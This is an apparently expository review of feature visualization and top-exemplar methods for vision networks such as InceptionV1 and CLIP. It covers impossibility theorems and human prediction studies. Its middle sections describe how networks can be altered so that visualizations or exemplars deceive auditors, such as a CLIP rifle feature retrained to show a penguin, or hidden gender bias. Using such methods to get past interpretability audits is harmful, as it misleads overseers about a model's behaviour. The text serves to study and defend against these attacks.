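Two affine units can reach their maximum on the same image, and their minimum on the same image, yet respond very differently to other images. Suppose an image has two pixels. Unit R gives the brightness of the left pixel a weight of 0.95 and the darkness of the right pixel a weight of 0.05, and unit S has these weights swapped. Both units reach their maximum when the left pixel is white and the right one is black, and their minimum when the colours are reversed, so both visualizations would suggest a detector for an edge between light and dark. But an all-white image gives R an activation of 0.95 and S an activation of only 0.05.

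This qualifies Olah and colleagues' argument that visualizations establish causes. Both pixels help make the unit fire, but the picture does not show how much each contributes, because each pixel goes to its limit whatever its weight. Similarly, a visualization with a mask and a web would not show whether the web alone is enough. Geirhos and colleagues note that a penalty during optimization could make affine functions easier to recover, since the more important pixel would then get the larger value. The constraints in real feature visualization might therefore add some information as well as distort the picture, though real neurons are far from affine.

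### Functions that change slowly

The partial exception in the table is the case where the user already knows the function's maximum rate of change, called its Lipschitz constant. In the single-pixel example, the function has a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1. If it cannot rise faster than 1 per unit of x, it must be the straight line between those points, so the user knows the whole function. With a limit of 1.5, its value at 0.5 lies between 0.25 and 0.75. The user can tell whether the value is nearer the minimum or the maximum in the outer thirds of the interval, but not in the middle third. With a limit of 2 or more, the value at 0.5 can be anything from 0 to 1. In general, the guarantee disappears once the limit, multiplied by the distance between the inputs that give the minimum and maximum, reaches twice the range of the function.

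This exception is hard to use for real networks. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, note that computing the exact constant is NP-hard, which makes it infeasible for large networks. They compared two substitutes for the output of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a simple guaranteed upper bound and the steepest slope measured on a sample of 200,000 images. The upper bound was about 40 orders of magnitude larger. They argue that the measured slope is much closer to the truth for realistic images. Even blending the 1,000 images with the steepest slopes in a ResNet-18 produced slopes less than twice as steep. But a steeper slope may exist elsewhere, so the measured slope is not a limit. For vision transformers, the type of network in some CLIP models, they report that no theoretical upper bound exists.

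The theory also suggests that people should find simpler units easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 InceptionV1 units, using an earlier experiment's measurements of how well people could interpret them. They started from each unit's 20 top photographs, ran feature visualization and recorded how sharply the optimization path turned. Units whose paths turned less in the first steps tended to be easier to interpret, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between turning and interpretability. The correlation was weaker over all 512 steps, and a second measure, the distance of the path from a straight line, had a correlation of 0.02. They call the evidence preliminary, and it is weak because only one of several attempts gave a moderate correlation.

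### From optimized images to top exemplars

The theorems concern a function's exact extremes. Geirhos and colleagues argue that the theorems could be extended to top exemplars, since two simple functions can share their five or ten highest points and differ elsewhere. They do not prove this extension, so what follows is an inference from their reasoning.

Suppose a page shows the 20 images that activate a neuron most in a dataset of a million, and the twentieth has an activation of 12 standard deviations. The page gives 20 activations and tells us that the other 999,980 are at most 12, but each of those could have any value up to that limit. If the lowest possible activation is 0, a guess of 6 could be wrong by as much as 6, and no rule that uses only the page can guarantee a smaller error. For images outside the dataset, the page doesn't even give an upper limit. The two lighthouse neurons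 in the earlier worked example differ in the activations that such a page doesn't show.

The distribution of a CLIP neuron's activations shows how many images activate it in the mid-range, but not what those images depict. Most images barely activate the neuron, so a user who guesses "near zero" every time will usually be about right. That guess does not use the exemplars, so its success is no evidence that they explain the neuron.

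Top exemplars also leave the breadth of a concept uncertain. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* gives the example of a neuron that activates only for pets. Its top images all show pets, but pets are animals, so "pet" and "animal" fit the images equally well. The researchers tested this problem on vision and language models. They took a correct description of a neuron and added it as a label to random inputs until about twice as many carried it. A score based only on strongly activating inputs did not fall for any neuron, because adding labels cannot lower the share of those inputs that carry the label.

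A careful reader can do somewhat better than that score. If the top exemplars for neuron 244 include Spider-Man but no other superhero, and the dataset has plenty of other superheroes, then the others probably excite the neuron less. The page doesn't show how much less. They might produce no response, or one just below the maximum.

### How much a worst-case result matters

These results concern what can be guaranteed, and real neurons may be less misleading than the functions in the proofs. Geirhos and colleagues reply that their counterexamples are very simple functions from large families, not contrived ones that a network would never learn. They concede that how often training produces such functions may depend on the data, and leave the question open because answering it would require solving major problems in learning theory. Their reply shows that misleading units are possible, but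 not that they are common. The monarch butterfly unit that Gale and colleagues studied in AlexNet is better evidence that such units occur, though it is only one example.

No experiment could meet this standard, because without some limit on how a function behaves, no finite set of measurements guarantees a good prediction for every other input. A million randomly chosen photographs would fail, as a single visualization does. But random photographs can support a guarantee about averages, which is what precision and recall require.

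*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) derives guarantees for how accurately a sample of images measures a description's fit to a neuron. Precision is the share of strongly activating images that show the described concept. Checking 738 randomly drawn images that activate the neuron strongly is enough to estimate it to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. Recall, the share of images showing the concept that activate the neuron strongly, needs 738 images that show the concept. If only one image in 1,000 shows it, finding that many would take about 738,000 random images. Choosing the best of 1,000 candidate descriptions on the same images raises the requirement to about 2,120, because with more candidates, a poor description is more likely to look good by luck. Top exemplars cannot support this kind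 of guarantee, since researchers select them for their high activations. Even with random images, the guarantee covers only images from the same source, and it does not establish what causes the neuron to fire.

Users also have knowledge that the theorems leave out. Someone who has studied hundreds of neurons may have learned that images resembling a neuron's visualization usually activate it, and in experiments people do predict activations better than chance. Geirhos and colleagues argue that this doesn't contradict the theorems, because a way of reading pictures that works for one function must fail for another with the same visualization, and the user cannot know in advance which function they are dealing with. That is correct, but how much it matters depends on how often each kind of function occurs in trained networks, which the theorems don't quantify. If the user's approach works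 for 95 neurons in 100, the user will seldom go wrong.

These results do rule out arguing from the picture alone. If a visualization of neuron 244 shows Spider-Man, we know that this particular image excites the neuron. To conclude that an ordinary photograph of Spider-Man also excites it, or that a photograph of a beetle does not, a researcher needs evidence from measured activations about how neurons in trained networks usually behave. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) supports similar advice about attribution methods, which score how much each part of an input contributed to a network's output. Some widely used ones can do no better than random guessing at inferring a model's behaviour, and running the model many times on the inputs in question can work better. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualizations to explore a network but not to confirm a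 claim about it. Experiments are needed to find out how often the pictures mislead in practice.

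## Experiments on altered and ordinary networks

The misleading functions in the impossibility proofs are far simpler than a real network. Geirhos and colleagues also built misleading units inside working image classifiers, and other researchers have since altered a CLIP model in a similar way. These altered networks show that a network can respond normally to photographs while the visualizations of its units are wrong, but they don't show that any ordinary network behaves this way, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unaltered network.

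### The fooling circuit

Their first altered network is InceptionV1 with a few extra units. InceptionV1's last layer has one unit for each ImageNet class, which leaves little doubt about what each unit should respond to. Suppose one unit responds to feathers and another to donuts. The researchers add a unit that copies the feather unit when the input is a photograph and the donut unit when the input comes from a visualization program. The new unit therefore detects feathers in photographs, but its visualization shows a donut.

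This "fooling circuit" needs a classifier that can distinguish photographs from synthetic pictures. This is easy because the program's pictures do not look like photographs at any step. The researchers' classifier correctly classified 99.49% of held-out test images. It did just as well when they switched off the random shifts and rotations that normally shape the pictures, although the pictures then looked quite different.

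The arithmetic is simple. Let d be the donut unit's activation and f the feather unit's. The classifier's output z is 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic picture, and k is a constant larger than any activation. Two intermediate units compute

b = max(0, d − kz) and c = max(0, f + kz − k)

and the new unit's activation is b + c. Suppose d is 3, f is 8 and k is 100. For a photograph, b is max(0, 3 − 100) = 0 and c is max(0, 8 + 100 − 100) = 8, so the new unit matches the feather unit. For a synthetic picture, b is 3 and c is max(0, 8 − 100) = 0, so it matches the donut unit. Small changes to a synthetic picture leave c at zero, so the gradient comes only from the donut unit and the program draws a donut.

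Geirhos and colleagues did this for the whole last layer, giving each unit the visualization of another unit 100 places away. InceptionV1's top-1 accuracy (how often its first choice is correct) fell only from 69.146% to 68.744%, because the classifier occasionally made mistakes. The altered network also gave the same answer as the original for 98.62% of the photographs in NINCO, a collection that contains none of ImageNet's classes. With a small change to the circuit, they could make a unit's visualization show any picture, such as the Mona Lisa.

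### Silent units

A second method needs no classifier and relies on the fact that a visualization usually excites a unit far more than any photograph does. In one layer of a ResNet-50, the researchers added a signal to each unit that is zero in the range of activations photographs produce and switches on only above it. Once the visualization program pushes a unit beyond that range, the added signal determines the picture. All 512 units in the layer then had nearly identical visualizations, and the network's accuracy did not change. The method also worked when the program started from a photograph instead of noise.

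The alteration leaves accuracy unchanged only when visualizations and photographs produce clearly different activations. Geirhos and colleagues repeated the experiment on a ResNet-50 trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to its input. In that network, some photographs activated units slightly more than the visualizations did, so the researchers had to let the added signal switch on at lower activations. Accuracy fell slightly, from 63.924% to 63.784%.

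### A CLIP feature that visualizes as a penguin

Both methods add parts to the network, which an auditor who knows the standard design could notice. In *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024) altered networks, including a CLIP model, by changing only their weights.

Their method uses the route that a visualization program takes from noise to a finished picture. Since the half-formed pictures along it do not resemble photographs, an attacker can retrain the network to respond differently along that route while keeping its responses to photographs nearly the same. Along the route, the attacker wants the activation to be

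C − (γ/2)‖t − q‖²

Here q is the list of numbers describing the current picture, t is the same list for the picture the attacker wants to appear, and ‖t − q‖ is the distance between them. The formula describes a hill with its peak at the target. The constant γ sets the hill's steepness, and C sets its height. The gradient points straight at the target from anywhere on the route. If the program's step size is ε, each step multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − εγ. With εγ at 0.1, the distance falls below 1% of the original after 44 steps. The proof covers only the plain version of the program, without random shifts and rotations, but in experiments the attack also worked with them.

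For the CLIP experiment, the researchers imagined a company that wants to hide its model's behavior from auditors. They trained a small weapon detector on top of CLIP ViT-L/14, a version of CLIP whose image encoder is a transformer, and deliberately trained it to classify assault rifles as non-weapons. An auditor might discover this by finding a feature that responds to rifles and noticing that it pushes the detector toward "non-weapon". To prevent that, the researchers retrained the model so that the rifle feature's visualization would show a gentoo penguin.

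The rifle feature is a direction, or weighted combination of coordinates, at layer 22 of the transformer, unlike the neurons in the 2021 article. The researchers obtained the weights by subtracting the average activations for 500 random ImageNet pictures from the average for 27 clear pictures of rifles. The method also works on single units, since they used it on output neurons in several other networks.

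| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Assault rifles classified as non-weapons | 100% | 100% |
| Other weapons classified as weapons | 99.30% | 98.04% |
| AUROC of the feature for rifles | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AUROC of the feature for penguins | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Similarity of the visualization to the penguin picture | 0.60 | 0.88 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random image of the concept gets a higher activation than a random image without it. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Another CLIP model computes the similarity score by comparing each visualization with the picture the researchers wanted to appear. The altered visualizations show a different penguin from the one in that picture, but of the same species and in a similar pose.

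By this measure, the feature still detected rifles perfectly, although its visualization showed something else. The new visualization was not entirely false, because the AUROC for penguins rose from 0.50 to 0.62, so the feature had acquired a slight preference for them. AUROC is also insensitive to a small share of false alarms. With about 50,000 test images, a value that rounds to 1.00 could still mean that some 250 other images outrank the average rifle picture, so the feature's precision could have changed without affecting the rounded score.

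Before the alteration, the feature's visualization clearly showed a rifle. Bareeva and colleagues had built the feature from pictures of rifles, so they already had good reason to expect it to respond to rifles. The visualization therefore agreed with independent evidence in an ordinary CLIP model. But this is a single feature that they chose for a demonstration, so it is little evidence of how often visualizations are right.

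Larger networks may be easier to alter. The researchers trained 16 versions of the classifier VGG on small pictures and altered each one so that the visualization of its cat unit showed a fish. Accuracy fell by 30 to 51 percentage points in the narrowest versions, but by only two to five in the widest. Altering CLIP ViT-L/14 took about five minutes on one graphics processor.

### Top exemplars as a check

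Because the retraining preserves the responses to ordinary images, Bareeva and colleagues suggest checking the top-activating images to detect the alteration. They compared the rifle feature's top 100 images before and after retraining. The Jaccard similarity, which is the number of images on both lists divided by the number on at least one, was 0.84, so the lists shared about 91 of their 100 images. The later list contained no penguins. An auditor who saw a penguin in the visualization but rifles in the top-activating images would know that something was wrong, even without access to the original model.

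The check was less clear for a ResNet-50 neuron that responds to wolf spiders, whose visualization the researchers had changed to a Dalmatian. The Jaccard similarity was 0.56, or about 72 shared images. The image that activated the altered neuron most strongly was a Dalmatian, the only one in the top 100. An auditor who looked only at that image would have thought it confirmed the false visualization, while a longer list would have exposed the conflict. In some other networks, the top images changed substantially, but a wider sample of strongly activating images often revealed the original concept.

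The researchers caution that their check needs labelled test images and may work less well when those images are unlike the model's training data. It still supports the 2021 CLIP article's practice of looking at exemplars alongside visualizations. If the two agree, this kind of error is less likely.

### Changing the exemplars

An attacker can also change which images activate a unit most. In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) retrained AlexNet to give its units different top images while keeping its classifications as similar as possible. In one attack, they reduced the activations of the ten top images for every channel in a layer. In the last convolutional layer, this replaced nearly all the top images of the channels they show, and accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. In another attack,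 they raised the activations of goldfish pictures until they ranked in the top ten for many channels in the layer.

The researchers focused on whole layers because changing one channel proves little. An attacker can remove a channel's top images simply by setting all its weights to zero, which reduced accuracy by only 0.2% for the channel they tested. They also checked whether the original behaviour had moved to a different channel and found little sign that it had.

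To measure how much each channel had changed, the researchers ranked a large set of images by activation before and after the attack and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the order is the same, 0 if the two orders are unrelated and −1 if the order is reversed. The average τ was 0.654 after the goldfish attack, so about 83% of all pairs of images stayed in the same order. After the other attack it was 0.530, or about 77% of pairs. The channels therefore kept much, but not all, of their behaviour. The goldfish were among the images that activated the altered channels most, so the exemplars were accurate about the strongest responses. They were misleading because they did not represent the channels' responses to other images.

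The feature visualizations of the altered channels hardly changed. One still suggested a cat, although most of the channel's top images were goldfish. An auditor would have been able to use the visualization to spot a problem with the exemplars, the reverse of the CLIP experiment. Nanfack and colleagues point out that they had not tried to change the visualizations, so the result does not show that visualizations are harder to manipulate.

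In a further experiment, they retrained AlexNet to hide a gender bias. The top images for some neurons had mostly shown people of one gender. Retraining made these images more balanced but left the model's bias almost unchanged. The gap between the two gender groups in how often the model recognized baseball players was about 77 percentage points before retraining and 73 afterwards.

A later attack, ProxPulse, changed both the top-activating images and the feature visualizations. In *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024) chose two target photographs and retrained networks to respond strongly to everything close to them. Most channels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer ended up with the same top images and very similar visualizations, while accuracy fell only from about 56.5% to 56.0%. Agreement between top images and visualizations therefore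 doesn't guarantee that either is representative.

However, only some of these results are good evidence of deception. In that last convolutional layer, Kendall's τ was 0.746, so about 87% of image pairs stayed in the same order. In the layer before it, τ was −0.276, and in a layer of ResNet-50 it was −0.377, so in both layers more pairs changed order than kept it. The units in those two layers no longer behaved as they had before, and the new pictures may have accurately shown what they now responded to.

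Bareeva and colleagues also tried ProxPulse on the wolf spider neuron. Depending on the setting, it reduced the network's accuracy from 76.13% to 69.03% or 58.51%, while their own method reduced it to 75.13%. ProxPulse also barely moved the visualizations toward the Dalmatian picture. This suggests that changing both a unit's visualizations and its top-activating images while preserving its function is harder than changing only one of them, although ProxPulse was a rival method and more tuning might have improved its results.

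### What the attacks assume

All these attacks require the attacker to alter the model before an auditor examines it and to anticipate the auditor's method. Gradient Slingshots, for example, manipulates optimization that starts from the noise standard visualization software uses, so an auditor who started from a very different point might avoid the manipulation. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a particular trick is easy to detect once auditors know about it, but expect attackers to respond with new ones.

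The released CLIP models do not fit this scenario. Researchers deliberately produced the misleading pictures in these experiments, and nothing in CLIP's training objective rewards a false visualization. A user who suspected that someone had tampered with a copy of CLIP could compare its weights with those OpenAI published.

The attacks undermine the argument that visualizations can be trusted because the network works well. A network can have a standard design, high accuracy and normal responses to photographs, yet have visualizations that show the wrong thing. CLIP's training shaped its responses to pictures from the internet, but did not directly control its responses to the noise and half-formed pictures that a visualization program generates along the way. Only measurement can show whether those responses are misleading in an ordinary network.

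### A check on an unaltered network

Geirhos and colleagues made such a measurement on an ordinary InceptionV1. In the fooling circuit, photographs and synthetic pictures affect the new unit through different parts of the network. If ordinary visualizations explain how a network processes photographs, they should activate many of the same intermediate units as photographs do. For instance, a visualization of the cat unit should activate the paw detectors that photographs of cats activate.

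The researchers tested this for units in the last layer, where each unit corresponds to a class. They put an image through the network and recorded all the activations in each layer. They then used a rank correlation to compare the activations for pairs of images. Some pairs were photographs of the same class, others were photographs of different classes, and others consisted of a photograph and a visualization of the same class. For each layer, they scaled the result as

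(v − d) / (s − d)

where v is the average correlation between visualizations and photographs of the same class, s is the average for two photographs of the same class, and d is the average for two photographs of different classes. A score of 1 means that a visualization of a cat resembles a photograph of a cat as closely as another such photograph does. A score of 0 means that the resemblance is no closer than between a cat and an airplane.

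The researchers used ten randomly chosen classes with ten visualizations each, and left out photographs the network misclassified. They computed only a fraction of the possible comparisons because comparing photographs across all 1,000 classes would have taken about 1,800 years.

The score was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In many early and middle layers, therefore, the activations for a cat visualization resembled those for a cat photograph no more than the activations for a pizza photograph did. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

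Visualizations may be unfamiliar to the network, but the ordinary unfamiliarity of any unusual image is not enough to explain their low scores. The researchers recalculated the two baselines using photographs from two sets outside ImageNet, NINCO and ImageNet-V2, which has new pictures of the ImageNet classes. Within each set, photographs of the same class were still much more similar to each other than visualizations were to photographs, except in the last few layers. However, visualizations may be far more unfamiliar to the network than anything in NINCO.

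Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualizations do not explain how networks process natural images. The measurements better support a narrower conclusion, because a score near 0 can have several causes.

### What a score near zero means

A low score means little in the earliest layers. Units there respond to edges and colours, and two photographs of cats may be hardly more alike in these respects than a cat and an airplane. The researchers accept that visualizations can reasonably differ from photographs in such details, and they base their argument on the later layers, where units respond to parts of objects and more complex patterns.

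The choice of baseline is a more serious problem. Any two photographs share some properties that synthetic pictures lack, such as natural lighting. Suppose the average correlation in some layer is 0.30 between photographs of cats and 0.20 between photographs of different classes. If the correlation between cat visualizations and cat photographs is also 0.20, the score is 0. But if cat visualizations have a correlation of only 0.10 with photographs of other classes, they resemble cat photographs more than other photographs by 0.10, the same margin as for real cat photographs. The score would not reflect this difference. Comparing visualizations of one class with photographs of another would reveal it, but this was not one of the three comparisons.

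The upper baseline may also be too demanding. Photographs of airplanes often share a blue sky as well as wings. A visualization that showed only what makes the airplane unit fire would leave out the sky, which would make it less similar to the photographs. Geirhos and colleagues describe the opposite error. If every cow in the training data stands on grass, a unit might respond only to the grass, yet a realistic visualization of a cow on grass would pass the check. They call the check necessary but not sufficient for a reliable visualization. The sky example suggests that even a good visualization need not score 1, but if it activated the same wing detectors as photographs do, it should still score clearly above 0 in the layers that contain those detectors.

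A visualization can also show the right subject even if it activates the unit in an unusual way. The Gradient Slingshots experiments provide some evidence of this. Before altering ten ResNet-50 class units, Bareeva and colleagues used CLIP to score how well each unit's visualization matched the name of its own class and the word "Dalmatian". All ten matched their own class better, with scores of 0.27 to 0.32, compared with 0.20 to 0.25 for "Dalmatian". Comparing the correct class with only one wrong class is an easy test, but together with the rifle feature, the result suggests that visualizations of ordinary units often show the right subject.

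The low scores therefore cast more doubt on a visualization's details than on its general subject. The argument about the whiskers in the cat and car neuron's visualization, for example, depends on such details. If a picture excites a unit through a combination of lower-layer activations that photographs rarely produce, its details show what can excite the unit but not what usually does.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to CLIP. The check covered ten units in the last layer of one classifier, and Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that other networks might give different results. They chose the last layer because each unit there has a known class. CLIP's concept neurons have no such labels, so a researcher would have to decide which photographs belong to a neuron before running the same check.

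Multimodal neurons are also harder to test this way. Neuron 244 responds to photographs of spiders and to the printed word "spider", which probably produce very different activations in the lower layers. Two images that both excite the neuron might then be no more alike in those layers than two unrelated images, so the baselines for 0 and 1 would be almost the same. A fair test would have to treat each facet separately, comparing face visualizations with photographs of faces and text visualizations with images of words.

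Even then, a high score for a faceted visualization would be hard to interpret, because it might come largely from the probe. VITAL raises the same problem, because it imitates the lower-layer activations of real images. Geirhos and colleagues recommend running their check on every new visualization method, but the check is a much weaker test of methods that already optimize for something close to what it measures.

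Top exemplars pass the check automatically because they are natural images. This is an advantage over synthetic pictures, but the check cannot detect the main weakness of exemplars. The goldfish images in the altered AlexNet would also have passed, even though they gave a false impression of what the channels responded to.

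## How well people predict a neuron from synthetic and natural images

A visualization may help a person work out what a unit responds to even if it activates the network quite differently from a photograph. Since 2020, researchers have tested this by showing people images that strongly activate a unit and asking them to predict its response to new images. In the experiments that compared photographs with visualizations made by the 2017 method, the photographs helped people at least as much.

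### The prediction task

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, designed the task that later studies have adapted. They used InceptionV1, treated each channel as a unit, and averaged its activation over the whole image.

In the main version, a participant sees two sets of nine reference images for a unit, one that activates the unit very strongly and one that produces very low activations. Between the sets are two new photographs, the query images, and the participant has to pick the one that also activates the unit strongly. Guessing is correct half the time. The participant clicks a confidence level from 1 to 3 below the chosen photograph, with no time limit, and then learns which answer was correct.

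The reference images are either synthetic images made with the 2017 method or photographs from ImageNet. The query images are always photographs, because the aim is to test how well people understand the unit's response to ordinary images.

This is a better test than asking people whether a picture looks meaningful, because a picture that does can still mislead them. In the fooling circuit described earlier, a unit responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualization clearly shows a donut. People would probably rate that picture as easy to understand, but they would predict the unit's responses badly if they relied on it.

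Borowski and colleagues used three units that earlier researchers had singled out as interpretable and asked participants to rate, from −100 to 100, how intuitively synthetic images explained the photographs that excite the same unit. Ratings differed widely between participants and averaged close to neutral.

People's confidence is also a poor guide to how well they understand a feature. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) asked people to describe features of six image models and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. People were most confident about the features of DINOv2, a model trained without labels, averaging 3.68. But their descriptions agreed with each other less for DINOv2 than for any other model, and in a separate task people were worst at pointing to where its features were active.

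### Photographs against visualizations in InceptionV1

In the first experiment by Borowski and colleagues, ten people familiar with convolutional networks made predictions for 45 units. In the second, 23 people, 13 of them without such experience, made predictions for another selection of 80 units. The second experiment also varied the number of reference images.

| Reference images | Correct with photographs | Correct with synthetic images |
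|---|---|---|
| First experiment: nine strong and nine weak | 92 ± 2% | 82 ± 4% |
| Second experiment: nine strong and nine weak | 91 ± 3% | 72 ± 4% |
| Second experiment: one strong | 73 ± 4% | 65 ± 5% |

The margins are two standard errors. Without reference images, participants in the first experiment did little better than chance, so the query images alone were not enough to identify the answer. The synthetic images therefore helped considerably, but the photographs helped more. In the first experiment, participants who answered correctly were about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with synthetic images, and much more often very confident.

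The direction of this difference is more certain than its size, since the gap grew from 10 percentage points to 19 in the second experiment with the same layout. Going from one strong image to the full set of 18 also raised accuracy more with photographs (18 points) than with synthetic images (7 points).

Experts did no better than lay people. This is evidence against the idea that reading visualizations well takes specialist training, although the groups were small and only some of the experts had worked with visualizations.

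Hand-picked units were not significantly easier to predict than random ones when the researchers analysed photographs and synthetic images separately, but a combined analysis found a small advantage (p = 0.035). The experiment included only nine hand-picked units, so it can't rule out a moderate effect. The CLIP article's main figure also selects the best picture for each unit, and the experiment didn't test the effect of that selection.

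The synthetic images were a worse guide to the units' behaviour than the photographs, even though their activations were almost always about ten times as high. Weak activation therefore does not explain the result. When the researchers stopped the optimization at the activation level that photographs reach, the synthetic images had less contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful.

Participants did better with photographs on average, but for some units they did better with synthetic images. For the hardest unit in the first experiment, only four of the ten participants answered correctly with photographs as references, while nine did so with synthetic images. For another unit, the result was reversed. Ten answers per unit are too few to establish much about any one unit, and extreme cases are likely to appear by chance among 45 units.

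### How extreme the query images were

These accuracies apply to the easiest comparisons the dataset could offer. For each unit, Borowski and colleagues ranked 50,000 ImageNet photographs by activation. In the main version of the task, the strong query image came from the top 110 and the weak one from the bottom 20. They measured activations before the network replaces negative values with zero, so the weak query image was one of those that pushed the unit's value furthest below zero, rather than one that merely failed to activate the unit.

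The researchers did this to measure the best performance people could achieve, and they warn that the results may not hold for less extreme images. An accuracy of 92% means that people can usually distinguish the two ends of a unit's range, but it is weak evidence of how well they can judge the images in between, which make up more than 99% of the dataset. A later study of nine models, including CLIP, also used harder query images.

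People can also succeed at the task without knowing what the unit detects. Some participants told Borowski and colleagues that if one query image clearly belonged with the weak references, they chose the other.

Colin and colleagues measured how accurately participants can answer this way. They kept the weak reference photographs but replaced the strong ones with photographs from the exact middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about what excites the unit. If the task measured only an understanding of what excites the unit, accuracy should have fallen to chance, which is 50%. Accuracy stayed clearly above chance, at 60.0% for ResNet-50 units (62 people) and 53.6% for units of ViT-B/32, a transformer (46 people).

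Part of the gap between 50% and 92% probably reflects knowledge of what the unit does not respond to. Subtracting ten points from the InceptionV1 results would be the wrong correction, because elimination works better for some networks than for others. Elimination also cannot explain the whole advantage of photographs over synthetic images, since the advantage remained when Borowski and colleagues showed only strong references.

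### Do synthetic images isolate causes?

A participant can choose correctly between two different photographs without knowing which part of an image matters. If every strong reference shows a dog's face, the participant will pick the query image with a dog, whether the unit responds to the whole face or only to the eyes. Visualizations should be better than photographs at showing which part matters, because an optimized image should contain mainly what raises the activation, while in photographs dogs' eyes nearly always appear with dogs' faces.

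In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested how well people can predict a unit's activation, using 18 InceptionV1 units. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and covered about 16% of the image with a plain square. A program tried every position for the square and kept the two versions with the highest and lowest activation. Participants saw both versions and had to pick the one that activates the unit more. To do this reliably, they needed to know which part of the photograph the unit depends on.

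The experiments involved 323 online workers, and the results cover 50 in each of five conditions. One group saw nine synthetic images and another saw nine photographs. A third saw five photographs and four synthetic images, and a fourth saw photographs that were blurred except for the patch that mattered most. The last group saw no reference images. Two of the researchers also did the task in every condition.

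| Reference images | Online workers | Two researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 67 ± 4% | 69 ± 5% |
| Photographs | 67 ± 3% | 73 ± 3% |
| Both | 67 ± 3% | 68 ± 4% |
| Blurred photographs | 66 ± 3% | 70 ± 4% |
| None | 60 ± 3% | 62 ± 3% |

All four kinds of reference image helped the online workers slightly compared with no images, and none helped significantly more than another. Simple rules that ignore the unit do nearly as well as the workers did with reference images. Zimmermann and colleagues found that always choosing the version in which the square covered less of the main object was right 63% of the time, as was always choosing the version in which it hid the less varied part of the image.

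Participants also often disagreed about individual trials. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, average agreement was no higher than about 0.40 in any comparison. People who saw only synthetic images agreed relatively little with each other, which suggests that they interpreted the same visualization in different ways.

The experiment provides no evidence that visualizations help people identify causes better than photographs do. It doesn't show that the two are equally good either, because the margins of error are wide enough that either could have an advantage of about five points. The square is also too coarse to separate nearby features. If it covers both a dog's eyes and most of its face, the task can't show whether a participant knows which of them matters.

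Participants may have predicted well from the photographs because they saw nine of them. If the photographs show dogs on grass, on sofas and in snow, a viewer can tell that the background does not matter, which a single photograph could not show. A viewer still can't tell which feature matters when several occur together in every photograph. Participants were probably not just matching categories, since the query photograph seldom had the same ImageNet label as the references.

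The result also concerns what people learn from visualizations, which may be less than the visualizations contain. A visualization may include exactly the pattern that drives a unit, yet look too strange for people to recognize that pattern in a photograph. A researcher with access to the network can cover part of an image and measure the activation directly instead of relying on human judgement.

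The condition that showed people both synthetic and natural images is the closest to the practice in the CLIP article. In this task, people predicted no better with both kinds of image than with either kind alone, though comparing the two can still reveal a misleading image.

### Tests of newer visualization methods

Both experiments used the 2017 method. Fel and colleagues ran a similar occlusion experiment in 2023 to evaluate their own method, MACO, which keeps each frequency in an image at the strength found in real photographs. They recruited 191 people and excluded 17 who scored significantly below chance, leaving 174. One group saw images made with the 2017 method, two groups saw MACO images, one with and one without a mask that hides the less important areas, and a control group saw no visualizations. Each person answered questions about VGG16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer.

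The researchers changed how they placed the squares after a pilot study with 42 people. In the pilot, they used the positions that left the activation highest and lowest, as Zimmermann and colleagues did. Even participants who saw no visualizations were right 83% of the time, because one square often covered only background. In the final version, one square was still where it reduced the activation most, but the other covered a different object or another part of the same object.

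Both kinds of MACO image helped significantly more than images made with the 2017 method, which did not help significantly more than no images. Fel and colleagues report the differences in log-odds. Converting these to odds shows that MACO images multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.0 with the mask and 2.5 without it, compared with no images. For example, if people who saw no images had been right 60% of the time, MACO images would have raised accuracy to about 75% with the mask and 79% without it.

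The same figures imply that the 2017 images multiplied the odds by about 1.3. In the earlier occlusion experiment, the rise from 60% to 67% among online workers corresponds to a factor of about 1.35. The two studies therefore give similar estimates of how much the 2017 method helps, although the effect was statistically significant in only one.

MACO's advantage may not extend to units like CLIP's concept neurons. All the units in this experiment were in the last layer, where each stands for an ImageNet class such as peacock, broccoli or cowboy boot. A participant who recognizes broccoli in the visualization can choose the version where the broccoli is visible. Units in inner layers don't stand for named classes. The experiment also had no group that saw photographs, so it doesn't show whether MACO images are better than exemplars.

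Görgün and colleagues tested inner units of ResNet-50 in 2025 with 42 participants. For nine randomly chosen units, participants were right 95.2% of the time with VITAL images, 88.9% with MACO images and 87.3% with images from the 2017 method. The researchers report no results for people who saw no images and no comparison with photographs. A no-image baseline matters because people without visualizations scored 83% in Fel and colleagues' pilot study. A comparison with photographs would be hard to interpret, because VITAL's images partly summarize a unit's top exemplars.

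In a separate study by the same team, 58 people rated visualizations. For inner units, they judged how well each visualization reflected the image patches that most activate the unit. VITAL scored much better than MACO, but these ratings measure resemblance to the patches, not how well either kind of picture represents the unit.

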